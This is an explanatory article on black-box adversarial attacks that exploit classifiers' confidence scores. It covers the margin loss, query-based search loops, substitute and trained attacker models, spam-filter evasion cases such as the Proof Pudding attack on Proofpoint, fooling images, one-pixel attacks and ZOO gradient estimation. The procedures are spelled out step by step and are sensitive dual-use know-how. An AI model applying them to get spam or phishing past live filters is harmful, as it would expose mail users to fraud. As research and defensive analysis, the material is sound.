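# Attacking One Machine-Learning Model with Another through Its Confidence Scores

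## What a confidence score tells an attacker

Small, deliberate changes to an input can make a machine-learning classifier give the wrong answer. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate email. Many classifiers also return a confidence score for each class, which indicates how strongly the input matches it. These scores start to change before the answer does, so anyone who can submit inputs and read the scores can search for a damaging change by trial and error, without knowing how the classifier works internally. A program does the searching, and in some attacks that program is itself a trained model.

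Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies all attacks of this kind as evasion attacks, which change the target model's input but not the model itself.

### Logits, scores and the margin

A neural network that classifies images typically ends in one raw number per class. These numbers are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

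p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of class i. Softmax turns logits of 2.00, 0.75 and 0.05 into probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Either set can serve as confidence scores, and *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of such attacks, groups attacks that use logits with those that use probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest score, and softmax never changes which class that is. A classifier that returns 0.70 is not guaranteed to be right seven times in ten, even though its outputs look like probabilities. This hardly matters to an attacker, who only compares the scores before and after a change to the input.

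The useful comparison is how far the current label leads its nearest rival, which the margin loss measures:

L(x, y) = f_y(x) − max_{t≠y} f_t(x)

In this formula, f_t(x) is the score of class t on input x, and y is the label that the classifier gave the original input. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, treat lowering the formula's value as the attacker's whole task. Once the value is negative, another class scores higher than y and the attack has succeeded.

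Suppose the three scores above are for "cat", "dog" and "rabbit" in a photograph. The attacker alters some pixels slightly and the scores become 0.66, 0.23 and 0.11. The label is still "cat", so an attacker who sees only the label cannot tell whether the change helped. With the scores, the attacker can see that the margin between "cat" and "dog" has fallen from 0.50 to 0.43 and knows to keep the change. Eight changes of that size would flip the label.

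Some attacks compare logarithms of the scores instead. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) does this because the logarithm magnifies small changes. The effect is largest when one class is far ahead. If two classes score 0.999 and 0.001 and a change doubles the lower score to 0.002, the plain margin falls from 0.998 to 0.996, while the difference of logarithms falls from 6.91 to 6.21. With softmax outputs, the difference of logarithms equals the difference between the two logits, so an attacker who gets probabilities to enough decimal places can calculate the logit difference.

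The margin loss as written suits an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do. A targeted attack has to produce one chosen label. In *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 59 attacks, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) define the targeted loss as the highest score among all the other classes minus the score of the chosen class. If the attacker in the example wants "rabbit", the loss starts at 0.60 and the same change lowers it to 0.55, so the attacker starts further from the goal and makes less progress than in the untargeted attack.

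### Budgets and the attack loop

Without a limit on the change, the problem is trivial, because the attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of a dog. The perturbation budget, written ε, caps the distance between the original and the altered input. For images, this distance is usually the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single number in the input. Krone and colleagues give typical budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of colour images 32 pixels square, and 0.05 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The cap is meant to ensure that a person would still see a cat. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK*, a review of 164 attacks, that researchers assume this rather than check it.

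The query budget caps the number of inputs the attacker may submit. Services charge for queries and limit their rate, and many near-identical images may attract attention. Krone and colleagues follow the common practice of stopping at 10,000 queries per image and counting the attack on that image as a failure. They average the query counts over the successes only. An attack that fails on all the hard images can therefore have a misleadingly low average, so the query count is of little use without the success rate.

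Within these two budgets, Fu and colleagues write the standard score-based attack as a short loop:

1. Query the target with the original input and record the margin loss.
2. Propose a changed input that stays inside the perturbation budget.
3. Query the target with the proposal and compute its loss.
4. Keep the proposal if the loss fell; otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss drops below zero or the queries run out.

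Most of the ingenuity goes into step 2. In random search, the attacker draws a change at random and relies on the comparison in step 4 to reject bad ones. In gradient estimation, the attacker first uses queries to estimate which direction lowers the loss. The attacker nudges the input a small distance h in some direction and divides the change in loss by h to approximate the slope in that direction. Repeating this in enough directions gives a rough version of the gradient, the list of how fast the loss changes with each number in the input. One turn of the loop can then take many queries, as Fu and colleagues note, so counting turns understates the number of queries used.

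### What comes back from a query

How well the loop works depends on how much of the score list the target returns. After the small change to the cat photograph, attackers with different levels of access would see the following.

| Type of attack | What the attacker sees | Does it show that the change helped? |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The target's parameters, and so every score and the exact gradient | Yes, and also which way to go next |
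| Score-based, full list | 0.66, 0.23, 0.11 | Yes |
| Score-based, top score only | "cat", 0.66 | Usually |
| Label-only | "cat" | No |
| Transfer, no queries | Nothing from the target | No |

A drop in the top score usually narrows its margin over the second score, but the margin can also widen. Suppose there is a fourth class and the scores go from 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04 to 0.66, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.11. The top score has dropped, but the margin has grown from 0.50 to 0.54 because the second score fell even more, while the two lowest scores rose.

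Suya and colleagues found only one attack in the literature designed for targets that return a few top scores. They built another by adapting a random-search method, and tested it on targeted attacks with only the top score visible and up to 100,000 queries per attack. It beat the earlier attack but did worse than one that uses only labels. An attacker who sees the top score also sees the label and could ignore the score, so the result reflects how little work had gone into this setting more than the value of a single score.

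Researchers disagree about how often real attackers can get scores. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, thought that they rarely can, and gave autonomous cars as an example of a system that an attacker can observe only through its decisions. Suya and colleagues looked at online prediction services and came to nearly the opposite view. These services often return scores for the most likely classes, and the models of Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition company, return up to 200 of them. Both groups are probably right about the systems they had in mind. The attacks in this field apply much more readily to a classifier behind a web interface than to one inside a vehicle.

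*A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) states that score-based methods do not work when the attacker sees only labels. The loop above would stall at once, because every proposal returns the same label until one flips it. Label-only attacks instead start from an input that the classifier already gets wrong. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an input such as random noise or, for a targeted attack, a picture from the chosen class. It then takes random steps towards the original photograph and rejects any step that brings back the correct label. The attacker has a very conspicuous adversarial example from the start and uses queries to make it less conspicuous, which usually takes many more queries than a score-based attack.

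### Substitute models and transfer

An attacker who cannot read the target's parameters can train or obtain a substitute model, or surrogate, whose parameters are available. The attacker can then apply white-box methods directly to the surrogate to produce adversarial examples, which often fool the target as well, a tendency called transfer.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a substitute for a handwritten-digit classifier, starting with as few as ten images of each digit. They queried the target for labels and trained a first substitute on the answers. They then found the directions in which the substitute's output changed fastest around each image, made synthetic images by stepping in those directions, and queried the target for their labels. Each round of retraining brought the substitute's decision boundaries closer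 to the target's. Training on random noise instead did not work. Adversarial examples made on the finished substitute fooled a network at MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, 84.24% of the time. Against models hosted by Amazon and Google, with much simpler logistic-regression substitutes, the rates were 96.19% and 88.94%. The paper states explicitly that the attacker saw only labels, although NIST describes the queries as score-based.

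The substitute need not resemble the target in design. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that adversarial examples carry over between models built with quite different techniques, including support vector machines and decision trees. Papernot and colleagues explain this partly by the correlation they found between the gradients of their substitutes and those of the target, which meant that a small change to an input tended to affect both models in a similar way.

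In a pure transfer attack, the attacker makes one attempt without feedback and cannot tell whether a failed example nearly worked. Many attackers therefore combine substitutes with queries, in what Suya and colleagues call hybrid attacks. The substitute supplies a good starting point or promising directions for step 2 of the loop, and the attacker uses the target's scores to decide which proposals to keep.

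### Procedures and trained attackers

The loop is an optimisation procedure that starts from scratch on every input. Krone and colleagues write that attacks without access to the target's internals typically aim to find each perturbation independently, with as few queries as possible. Using a substitute does not change this, because the substitute only imitates the target and a procedure still carries out the attack.

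The alternative is to train a model to attack. It outputs altered inputs, the target's responses to them supply a loss or a reward, and training adjusts the attacking model's parameters until its outputs fool the target. The trained model can then immediately turn a new input into a candidate adversarial example. This is the only case in which one learned model literally attacks another. Training uses the same signal as the procedure, but when the margin falls, it reinforces whatever in the attacking model produced the change instead of just keeping that change to one picture.

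Some attacking networks are trained with the target's gradients instead of its scores. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017), Baluja and Fischer used this white-box method to train feed-forward networks to alter images so that a target classifier would misread them. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists two drawbacks: each network could aim at only one wrong class, and its examples transferred poorly unless it had trained against several classifiers at once. Jamie Hayes and George Danezis trained an attacking network that Brendel and colleagues class as score-based. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the network cut a target's accuracy from 99.4% to 0.77% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 91.4% to 6.8% on CIFAR-10. These figures don't show how many queries the training took.

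Training an attacker saves queries only if it is then used on enough images. Suppose training takes 100,000 queries and a procedure averages 100 queries per image. The trained attacker is then worthwhile only for someone with more than a thousand images to alter, and only if it works about as reliably on new images as the procedure does. Training on scores also limits the attacker to targets that return them. *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) points out that an earlier attack, which trained reinforcement-learning agents (programs that learn from rewards) on the target's confidence values, does not apply to targets that return only a label.

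The attack that Krone and colleagues propose falls between a procedure and a trained attacker. It trains a new critic and actor for each image. The critic is a very small neural network that predicts the score difference a given perturbation would produce, and the actor is a probability distribution over perturbations that shifts towards those the critic rates highly. Between queries, the attack updates the critic 40 times and the actor 120 times, so most of the trial and error happens on the critic and requires no queries. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier, the attack fooled the target on every image, with a median of 50 queries.

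## Email filters attacked by other classifiers, 2004 and 2019

Spammers had a financial reason to fool classifiers years before researchers tried to do it with photographs. In 2002 Paul Graham, a programmer whom some regard as the father of the Bayesian spam filter, said he thought spammers would fail. Adding neutral words to a sales pitch does not help much. As John Graham-Cumming recounts in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Paul Graham argued that a spammer would need words that appear unusually often in the recipient's own legitimate mail, such as friends' names and terms from work. These differ from person to person, and he saw no way for a spammer to discover them.

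In 2004, Graham-Cumming showed that a spammer who can learn which messages got through a spam filter can evade it by training a second filter on the first one's decisions.

### A filter as a list of word weights

Paul Graham's kind of filter relies on naive Bayes, a method that counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. It is naive because it treats each word as independent of all the others. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write the calculation as a sum of logarithms:

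score = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ_i log [P(X_i | spam) / P(X_i | legit)]

The first term reflects the share of incoming mail that is spam. Each later term is the weight of one feature of the message, usually a word. The weight is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail, or "ham". The filter blocks the message if the total is above a threshold.

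Suppose a filter has seen equal amounts of spam and ham, so that the first term is zero, and blocks anything that scores above 1.00. A spammer starts with a pitch that contains two telling words and then adds two others. Counting only these four words, the score develops like this:

| Word | Share of spam with the word | Share of ham with the word | Weight | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "refinance" | 8% | 1% | +2.08 | 2.08 |
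| "offer" | 6% | 2% | +1.10 | 3.18 |
| "meeting" | 1% | 4% | −1.39 | 1.79 |
| "attached" | 2% | 6% | −1.10 | 0.69 |

The pitch alone scores 3.18, and the filter blocks it. The same pitch with both extra words scores 0.69 and gets through. Graham-Cumming (2004), in the mailing-list post *spam classification breaker*, attributed this weakness to the filters accepting a hammy word wherever it appears in the message.

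Adding "meeting" moves the message's score almost two thirds of the way to the threshold, but the filter still blocks the message. A spammer who cannot see the score would conclude that the word was useless.

### Graham-Cumming's second filter

At the 2004 Spam Conference at MIT, Graham-Cumming presented two ways of attacking POPFile, a naive Bayes filter he worked on. He called both "poisoning", although neither required tampering with the filter's training data, which is what security researchers now mostly mean by the word.

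In the passive attack, he added random words to a short spam message without getting any feedback. POPFile let through 0.04% of the altered messages.

The active attack also began with random words, but each message carried a web bug, an image stored on the sender's server that many mail programs of the time fetched automatically when the user opened the message. Graham-Cumming knew that a message had arrived when the server received a request for its image. He then trained another Bayesian filter on the message's random words. After he had sent 10,000 messages to a single user, this second filter produced a small set of words that could get a spam past the first.

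A Bayesian filter normally learns from a user who marks mail as spam or ham. The second filter learned from POPFile's decisions instead, which made it an early but partial substitute model. Its training data was also poor. If messages with random words got through at the same rate as in the passive attack, the first few thousand would have produced only one or two deliveries. An untriggered web bug was ambiguous too, because POPFile might have blocked the message or the user might not have opened it.

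Graham-Cumming concluded that the attack "worked, but was impractical". Ten thousand messages is a lot to send to one person, especially to get a word list fitted to that person's mail. He also notes that turning off remote images defeats the attack completely.

Skip Montanaro, a reader of the mailing list, suggested an easier method, collecting words from web pages and archived posts that mention the victim's address. Graham-Cumming replied that he had already tried it, and that around 40% of the uncommon words he found near his own address were "pure ham". He thought the method practical, though less effective than the one with feedback. It poses a problem for Paul Graham's argument because people use a good deal of their private vocabulary in public, where an attacker can collect it without access to the filter.

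Results for attacks without feedback depended heavily on the filter. Greg Wittel and Felix Wu found in 2004, according to Graham-Cumming, that adding 100 random words or just 50 common English words got spam past the filter SpamBayes, but that neither method worked on another filter, CRM-114. Critics objected that the test messages had almost no header information, which most real filters use heavily.

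### Testing words at the boundary

Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek saw why the active attack needed so many messages. It tested words in random batches, and a batch taught the attacker something only if it happened to be strong enough to get the whole message through. They proposed to start from a message that the filter only just blocks, where a single word can change the outcome. Their procedure has four steps:

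1. Take one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts.
2. Remove words from the accepted message that the spam does not contain, then add words from the spam, and query the filter after each change.
3. Stop as soon as the filter blocks the result. The last two versions differ by one word and lie on opposite sides of the threshold.
4. Add each word in a dictionary, one at a time, to the version that the filter just blocked. If the message now gets through, that word is a good one.

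If the barely blocked message in the example above scores 1.20, adding "meeting" lowers the score to −0.19 and adding "attached" lowers it to 0.10, so both words pass the test. A word with a weight of −0.10 only lowers the score to 1.10, so the attack misses it. Lowd and Meek call this attack First-N because it stops after finding the first N good words.

A longer version, Best-N, ranks the words by strength, again without seeing any score. The attacker first adds a spammy word to the barely blocked message. If that word weighs 1.00, the score rises to 2.20. Adding "meeting" still gets the message through, at 0.81, but adding "attached" leaves it at 1.10 and the filter blocks it, so the attacker learns that "meeting" is the stronger word. Repeating the test with spammy words of lower and higher weight gradually isolates the strongest words in the list.

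Lowd and Meek tried both attacks on filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, which volunteers had labelled as spam or legitimate. They tested on another 10,000 messages from the first eight days of May 2004. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, or maxent, which here is logistic regression. Both add up word weights and compare the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes derives the weights from counts of each word, while maxent training picks the weights that best separate spam from legitimate mail. Both filters wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that Lowd and Meek attribute partly to users' labelling mistakes. The filters were even easier to attack when the rate was 5%.

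The measure of success was the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through:

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maxent: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, best word list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

With queries, then, 30 words were enough against either filter, compared with up to 150 without them.

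The passive figures make the attack look somewhat easier than it would be, because a spammer without feedback would not know which word list to choose. Lowd and Meek picked words that were common in ordinary English text and rare in an archive of spam. With their list from Reuters news articles, the attack needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 735 against maxent. With a list from USENET, an early network of discussion groups, it needed 257 against naive Bayes and 149 against maxent. Adding random dictionary words made spam easier for both filters to catch, because so much spam already contained random words that an arbitrary word had become slightly suspicious.

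The maxent filter was more accurate than naive Bayes, missing 31% fewer spams, but an attacker who could query it needed far fewer words to get spam past it. Its weights were more extreme. The single best word moved a typical blocked spam 63% of the way to the threshold, compared with 13% for the best word against naive Bayes. Training the maxent filter to prefer smaller weights raised the number of words needed by 60% to 100%, but it was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

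Whether the queries are worth sending depends on how many accounts the filter protects. Lowd and Meek reckon that 100,000 test emails are reasonable for getting 10 million spams past a filter, but that even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. On that view, Graham-Cumming's attack was impractical mainly because it had one victim. A filter shared by all the customers of a large mail provider is a much better target.

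All of these attackers learned at most whether each message got through, so their attacks were what the field calls label-only, although later work on confidence scores follows the same logic. A score would have made the job much easier. Because the filter adds up its weights, adding a word to a message changes the score by that word's weight. An attacker who saw precise scores could start from any message, without finding the boundary, and measure the weights of all 23,000 words in Lowd and Meek's dictionary with 23,001 queries. Best-N used well over twice as many queries and produced only an approximate ranking.

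Lowd and Meek found one defence that worked, which was to retrain the filter often. They added good words to the spam in a set of 5,000 messages and gave those messages extra weight in training. The words came from lists of 1,000 that the attacks had produced, and were added to each spam message in random order until it got past the filter or had received 100 of them. Before retraining, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% less spam when the words came from the First-N list and 87% less when they came from the Best-N list. The maxent filter blocked over 99% less in both cases. After retraining, the amount of blocked spam was within 1.5% of its original level under every attack.

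That is an impressive recovery, but the attack in this test apparently kept using its old word lists. A persistent spammer would query the retrained filter and compile a new list. The researchers "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. They had less faith in giving inconsistent answers, since an attacker can repeat a query and average the results. Graham-Cumming's simpler lesson from the same work was to give spammers no feedback of any kind, including through web bugs, server errors and non-delivery reports.

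### Proof Pudding

In 2019 a commercial filter turned out to reveal much more than one bit, partly through non-delivery reports. Proofpoint, an email security company, sold a product that could add a header named X-Proofpoint-Spam-Details to scanned messages so that customers could see their scores. If an outsider wrote to an address that did not exist, the customer's mail server might bounce the message back with the header still attached, allowing the outsider to read its score.

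Will Pearce and Nick Landers, researchers at Silent Break Security, wrote code called Proof Pudding to exploit this and presented it at the security conference DerbyCon. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), they describe its purpose as stealing scored datasets and creating a copy-cat model. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a copy of a case record from MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the steps.

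The researchers collected emails, each with several scores. After checking how the scores correlated, they chose one called "mlxlogscore", which generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer mail. They trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in an email, ignoring word order, and then searched the network for words that strongly influenced its prediction. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" raised the score, while "software", "99" and "unsub" lowered it. The researchers used these findings to write emails that the real system scored favourably and let through.

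The word "tyson" would have been hard to guess. Its effect on the filter looks like an accident of the mail the filter had learned from, and a passive attacker working from news articles would have had little reason to try it. Graham-Cumming's second filter could in principle have found such a word, but each of his messages returned at most one bit of information, while a score between 1 and 999 can carry almost ten. Pearce and Landers could also search their copy of the filter without sending more messages to the target.

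The quality of the copy is harder to judge, because the case record, Proofpoint and MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the entry for the flaw in the public register of software vulnerabilities, all omit its accuracy and the number of emails used to build it. The copy may not have needed to be very accurate, since an attacker who wants a list of helpful words needs the direction of each word's effect more than its exact size. Still, a claim that the emails bypassed the live system would be more informative with a success rate.

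The official severity rating is low, at 3.7 out of 10. According to MITRE's entry, the rating counts a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. It in effect treats the flaw as an information leak and does not count the spam that gets through as a result. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists a rating of 4.3, or medium, under an older version of the scale. The category system did not fit the flaw very well either. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) files it under "Incorrect Comparison", a label for ordinary programming errors.

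Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepts that all versions of the product were affected but disputes how much this mattered. MLX, the engine the researchers copied, detected only spam and did not help block viruses or malware. The "mlxlogscore" was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block anything. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. The vast majority of customers also ran a newer engine, which updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so a copy made from one batch of scores would not match it.

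An interim score is still useful to an attacker if it tends to move with the final decision, and the researchers chose this one because it correlated with the system's other scores. Frequent updates are a stronger objection. They are essentially Lowd and Meek's retraining done more often, and whether they help depends on how much each update changes the word weights, which Proofpoint does not specify. The point about separate scoring for each recipient repeats Paul Graham's argument of 2002. Such scoring forces the attacker to start again with every victim, though POPFile's case shows that an attack is still possible.

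As a remedy, Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail for non-existent recipients before it reached a server that might bounce it. Customers could also switch off the header containing the scores, which had been included for convenience. According to the company, switching it off had "no impact on product effectiveness".

### Whether criminals do this

Two researchers carried out Proof Pudding, so PromptRiskDB labels it "exercise". The attacks of 2004 and 2005 were also exercises, since Graham-Cumming attacked a filter from his own project and Lowd and Meek attacked filters they had trained themselves. The same is true of many of the best-known "real-world" attacks on machine learning. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), a review of such cases that includes a spam filter, has a separate category for attacks that academics carried out on realistic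 or live systems without malice.

Real spammers did add innocent words to their messages. Lowd and Meek describe this as one of spammers' most common techniques, and Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, complained that such tricks kept turning up even though they rarely worked. But this is the passive attack, and it is much harder to find a criminal who sent test messages, recorded the filter's results and trained a model on them.

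In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), a group from universities and industry, looked for evidence of more sophisticated methods. They began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. Apruzzese (2023) says in his slides that they found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. The database does contain a report on Proof Pudding, but its text comes from the Proof Pudding researchers' own code repository.

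The group then asked a well-known security company for data from a phishing detector in daily use. The detector used deep learning to recognise phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to collect passwords. In July 2022, about 9,000 samples lay close to the detector's decision boundary, which made their classification uncertain. The group examined 100 phishing pages that had evaded the detector.

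A query attack would leave a page near the detector's decision boundary, but a phisher can also produce one by chance when changing a logo or rearranging a form. Detectors of this type check whether a page looks like a well-known brand's, as Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues explain in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023), so a cruder imitation can be enough to confuse them. Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* (2023), the announcement of a talk by two members of the group, lists 11 evasion tactics that phishers use.

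In at least one case, the attackers were probably not researchers. PromptRiskDB labels *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* an "incident" rather than an "exercise". It concerns adversarial examples found in the logs of a commercial phishing detector, possibly the same one. The attackers are unknown. Such logs show that somebody made pages that were hard for the detector to classify, but not whether that person used an algorithm to make them.

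The slogan in the paper's title also covers fewer attacks than it seems to. Random search uses confidence scores without computing a gradient, and Proof Pudding's list of good words did not require one either. So even if no criminal has ever computed a gradient, some may have searched by trial and error. The incident database is not enough to determine whether any did, because it relies on people noticing and reporting attacks, and a spammer with a working word list has good reason to keep quiet.

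Later work on network intrusion detection, which looks for attacks in computer traffic, has mostly repeated the finding. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites it to support the claim in its title, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still relies on it. The 2026 paper adds that outsiders are not supposed to be able to query such systems, so changes made without feedback are the more realistic threat. That reason is much weaker for email, because a mail filter has to process messages from strangers, and Graham-Cumming needed only an image link to find out how the filter had classified a message.

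## Evolved images and pixel-by-pixel gradient estimates, 2014 to 2017

A spam filter that adds up word weights gives each word the same weight in every message, so a spammer can reuse one list of good words. Neural networks that classify images are less convenient to attack because the effect of a pixel depends on the pixels around it. A change that makes the network misclassify one photograph may do nothing to the next, so an attacker who sees only scores usually has to search again for each picture. Between 2014 and 2017, researchers searched first with evolutionary algorithms and trial and error, then by estimating the gradient one pixel value at a time.

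### Images evolved from noise

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, did not start from a photograph at all. They used an evolutionary algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, to produce images that a classifier would label with high confidence. The algorithm kept the best image found so far for each class and repeated four steps:

1. Pick one of the stored images at random.
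2. Mutate it by changing some of its numbers at random.
3. Give the result to the classifier and read the score for every class.
4. If the new image scores higher for a class than the stored one, replace the stored one.

The last step is selection, which uses the confidence score as the fitness, the quantity to be maximised. A mutant can replace the stored image of any class, so a picture that began as an attempt at one class sometimes ends up as the best example of another.

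In the simplest version, the images started as random noise, and each pixel value had a chance of mutating that began at 10% and fell over time. The first target was LeNet, a small network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. For each of the ten digits, evolution took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that looked like television static but that LeNet classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

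AlexNet, a larger network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations the median score was only 21.59%, although the images for 45 classes reached 99%. Nguyen and colleagues then mutated small networks that compute each pixel's colour from its position, instead of mutating the pixels directly. Images made this way tend to have symmetry and repeated patterns. Their median score reached 88.11% in 5,000 generations, compared with 86.7% for real photographs that AlexNet classified correctly.

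These "fooling images" are made without an original picture or a perturbation budget, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. A slightly altered photograph of a cat still looks like a cat and typically lies just across the boundary from the correct class. But a fooling image looks like nothing in particular and can lie deep inside the region the classifier assigns to a class, far from any photograph. Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that these regions are much larger than the areas the training images occupy. A classifier trained only to tell classes apart has to detect the features that distinguish them, but not whether the whole picture makes sense. The evolved "baseball", for instance, had red stitching on a white background but no recognisable ball.

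Adding the fooling images to the training data as a separate class did not protect the MNIST network. After 14 rounds of retraining, evolution still found new images with a median confidence score of 99.15%. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained ImageNet network had probably learned to recognise the style of the images, since it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of pattern generator into the fooling class.

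### Searching for a few pixels

In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) went back to altering real pictures. They began by changing one randomly chosen pixel and checking whether the label changed. When they allowed extreme values, each such change flipped the label for almost 80% of the pixels they tried in CIFAR-10 images. But those values were far outside the range a real image can contain, so the result has little practical use as an attack.

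Their second method, a greedy local search, kept every value within range. It tested a random 10% of the pixels one at a time, read the probability of the correct class after each test, and altered the five pixels that had lowered it most. The next round tested only pixels near those five, and the search continued for at most 150 rounds.

On one CIFAR-10 network, the search raised the error rate from 11.65% to 97.63% while changing 3.75% of the pixels on average. On an ImageNet network, it raised the error rate from 58.27% to 93.59% while changing 0.43% of the pixels. The final ImageNet error rate overstates the attack's effect, because the network already misclassified most of the images without it. The attack made the network misclassify about 85% of the images it had originally classified correctly.

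The search also gained some information about the gradient without computing it. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan ranked each image's pixels by the size of their gradient, and the top tenth contained 23% of the pixels the search had chosen, against the 10% expected by chance. The method's weakness is that it limits the number of altered pixels without minimising the overall change. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019) object in *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* that the resulting noise is often easier to see.

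Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, limited the attack to a single pixel, which could be changed by any amount. Each candidate consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. Differential evolution, an evolutionary algorithm, starts with 400 candidates and makes 400 new ones per generation by combining existing candidates. Each new candidate is compared only with its own parent, and the fitter of the two is kept, which keeps the population varied. For targeted attacks, the fitness is the probability the model assigns to the chosen class.

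The paper's best-known figures are success rates of 64% to 73% against three networks, on a version of CIFAR-10 from the competition site Kaggle that contains blurred and otherwise damaged images. This test included pictures that the networks had already misclassified, and even random one-pixel changes worked on 49.70% of the images against one network. When Su and colleagues used the original CIFAR-10 and only correctly classified pictures, the rates were 23% to 35%. The second test is fairer, and a later study, *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), also counts only correctly classified pictures. It studies one-pixel attacks separately from the usual attacks, which make small changes across the whole image, because a network vulnerable to one kind may resist the other.

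On ImageNet the attack fooled AlexNet on 16.04% of the test images. It needed an average of 12,400 to 25,600 queries, depending on the network. Evolutionary attacks can need fewer queries when they may alter the whole picture slightly. Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, fooled an ImageNet classifier on 99.5% of images with a median of 276 queries and a budget of 6/255. The two results are not directly comparable because the attacks work under different kinds of limit, and Lapid and colleagues complain that papers often make such comparisons.

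### How ZOO estimates a gradient

In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) adapted one of the strongest white-box attacks of the time, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, replacing every part that required access to the network's internals. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses only a function's values and not its derivatives.

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for an image x that minimises

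‖x − x₀‖² + c · f(x, t)

The first term is the squared Euclidean distance from the original image x₀, so it penalises visible changes. The second is the loss for the target class t, and c sets how much the loss counts. Carlini and Wagner computed the loss from the logits. ZOO uses the logarithms of the returned probabilities instead:

f(x, t) = max{ max_{i≠t} log F_i(x) − log F_t(x), −κ }

Here F_i(x) is the probability of class i. The experiments mostly set κ to zero, so the loss reaches its minimum of zero once the target class is as probable as its strongest competitor. After that, the attack can lower its objective only by making the change to the image smaller. For an untargeted attack, ZOO applies the same lower limit to the margin loss, computed on log-probabilities.

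As in the attack of Krone and colleagues, the logarithms make small changes visible when one class is far ahead. In one of ZOO's experiments, the target gave a photograph a score of 97.0% for "bagel" and 0.0006% for "grand piano". Doubling the piano's score would barely change the difference between the two scores, but it would lower the difference between their logarithms from 11.99 to 11.30. ZOO in effect recovers the logit-based loss that Carlini and Wagner read from inside the network.

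ZOO still needs the slope of the loss. For each number x_i in the image, it queries the target twice, once with the number slightly raised and once with it slightly lowered:

g_i = [f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)] / (2h)

The vector e_i is 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else, so only one number changes. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001. If the two queries give losses of 11.9932 and 11.9928, the slope is 0.0004 divided by 0.0002, or 2. The loss rises with x_i, so the attack lowers x_i. Taking the difference symmetrically keeps the error small, roughly proportional to h². The estimate does not have to be very accurate, because attacks can work using only the sign of each slope.

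Estimating a full gradient requires two queries for every number in the image. Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier in the experiments, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. Each image therefore contains 268,203 numbers, and a full gradient requires 536,406 queries. At 10 milliseconds per query, a single step takes about an hour and a half, and an attack may need hundreds of steps.

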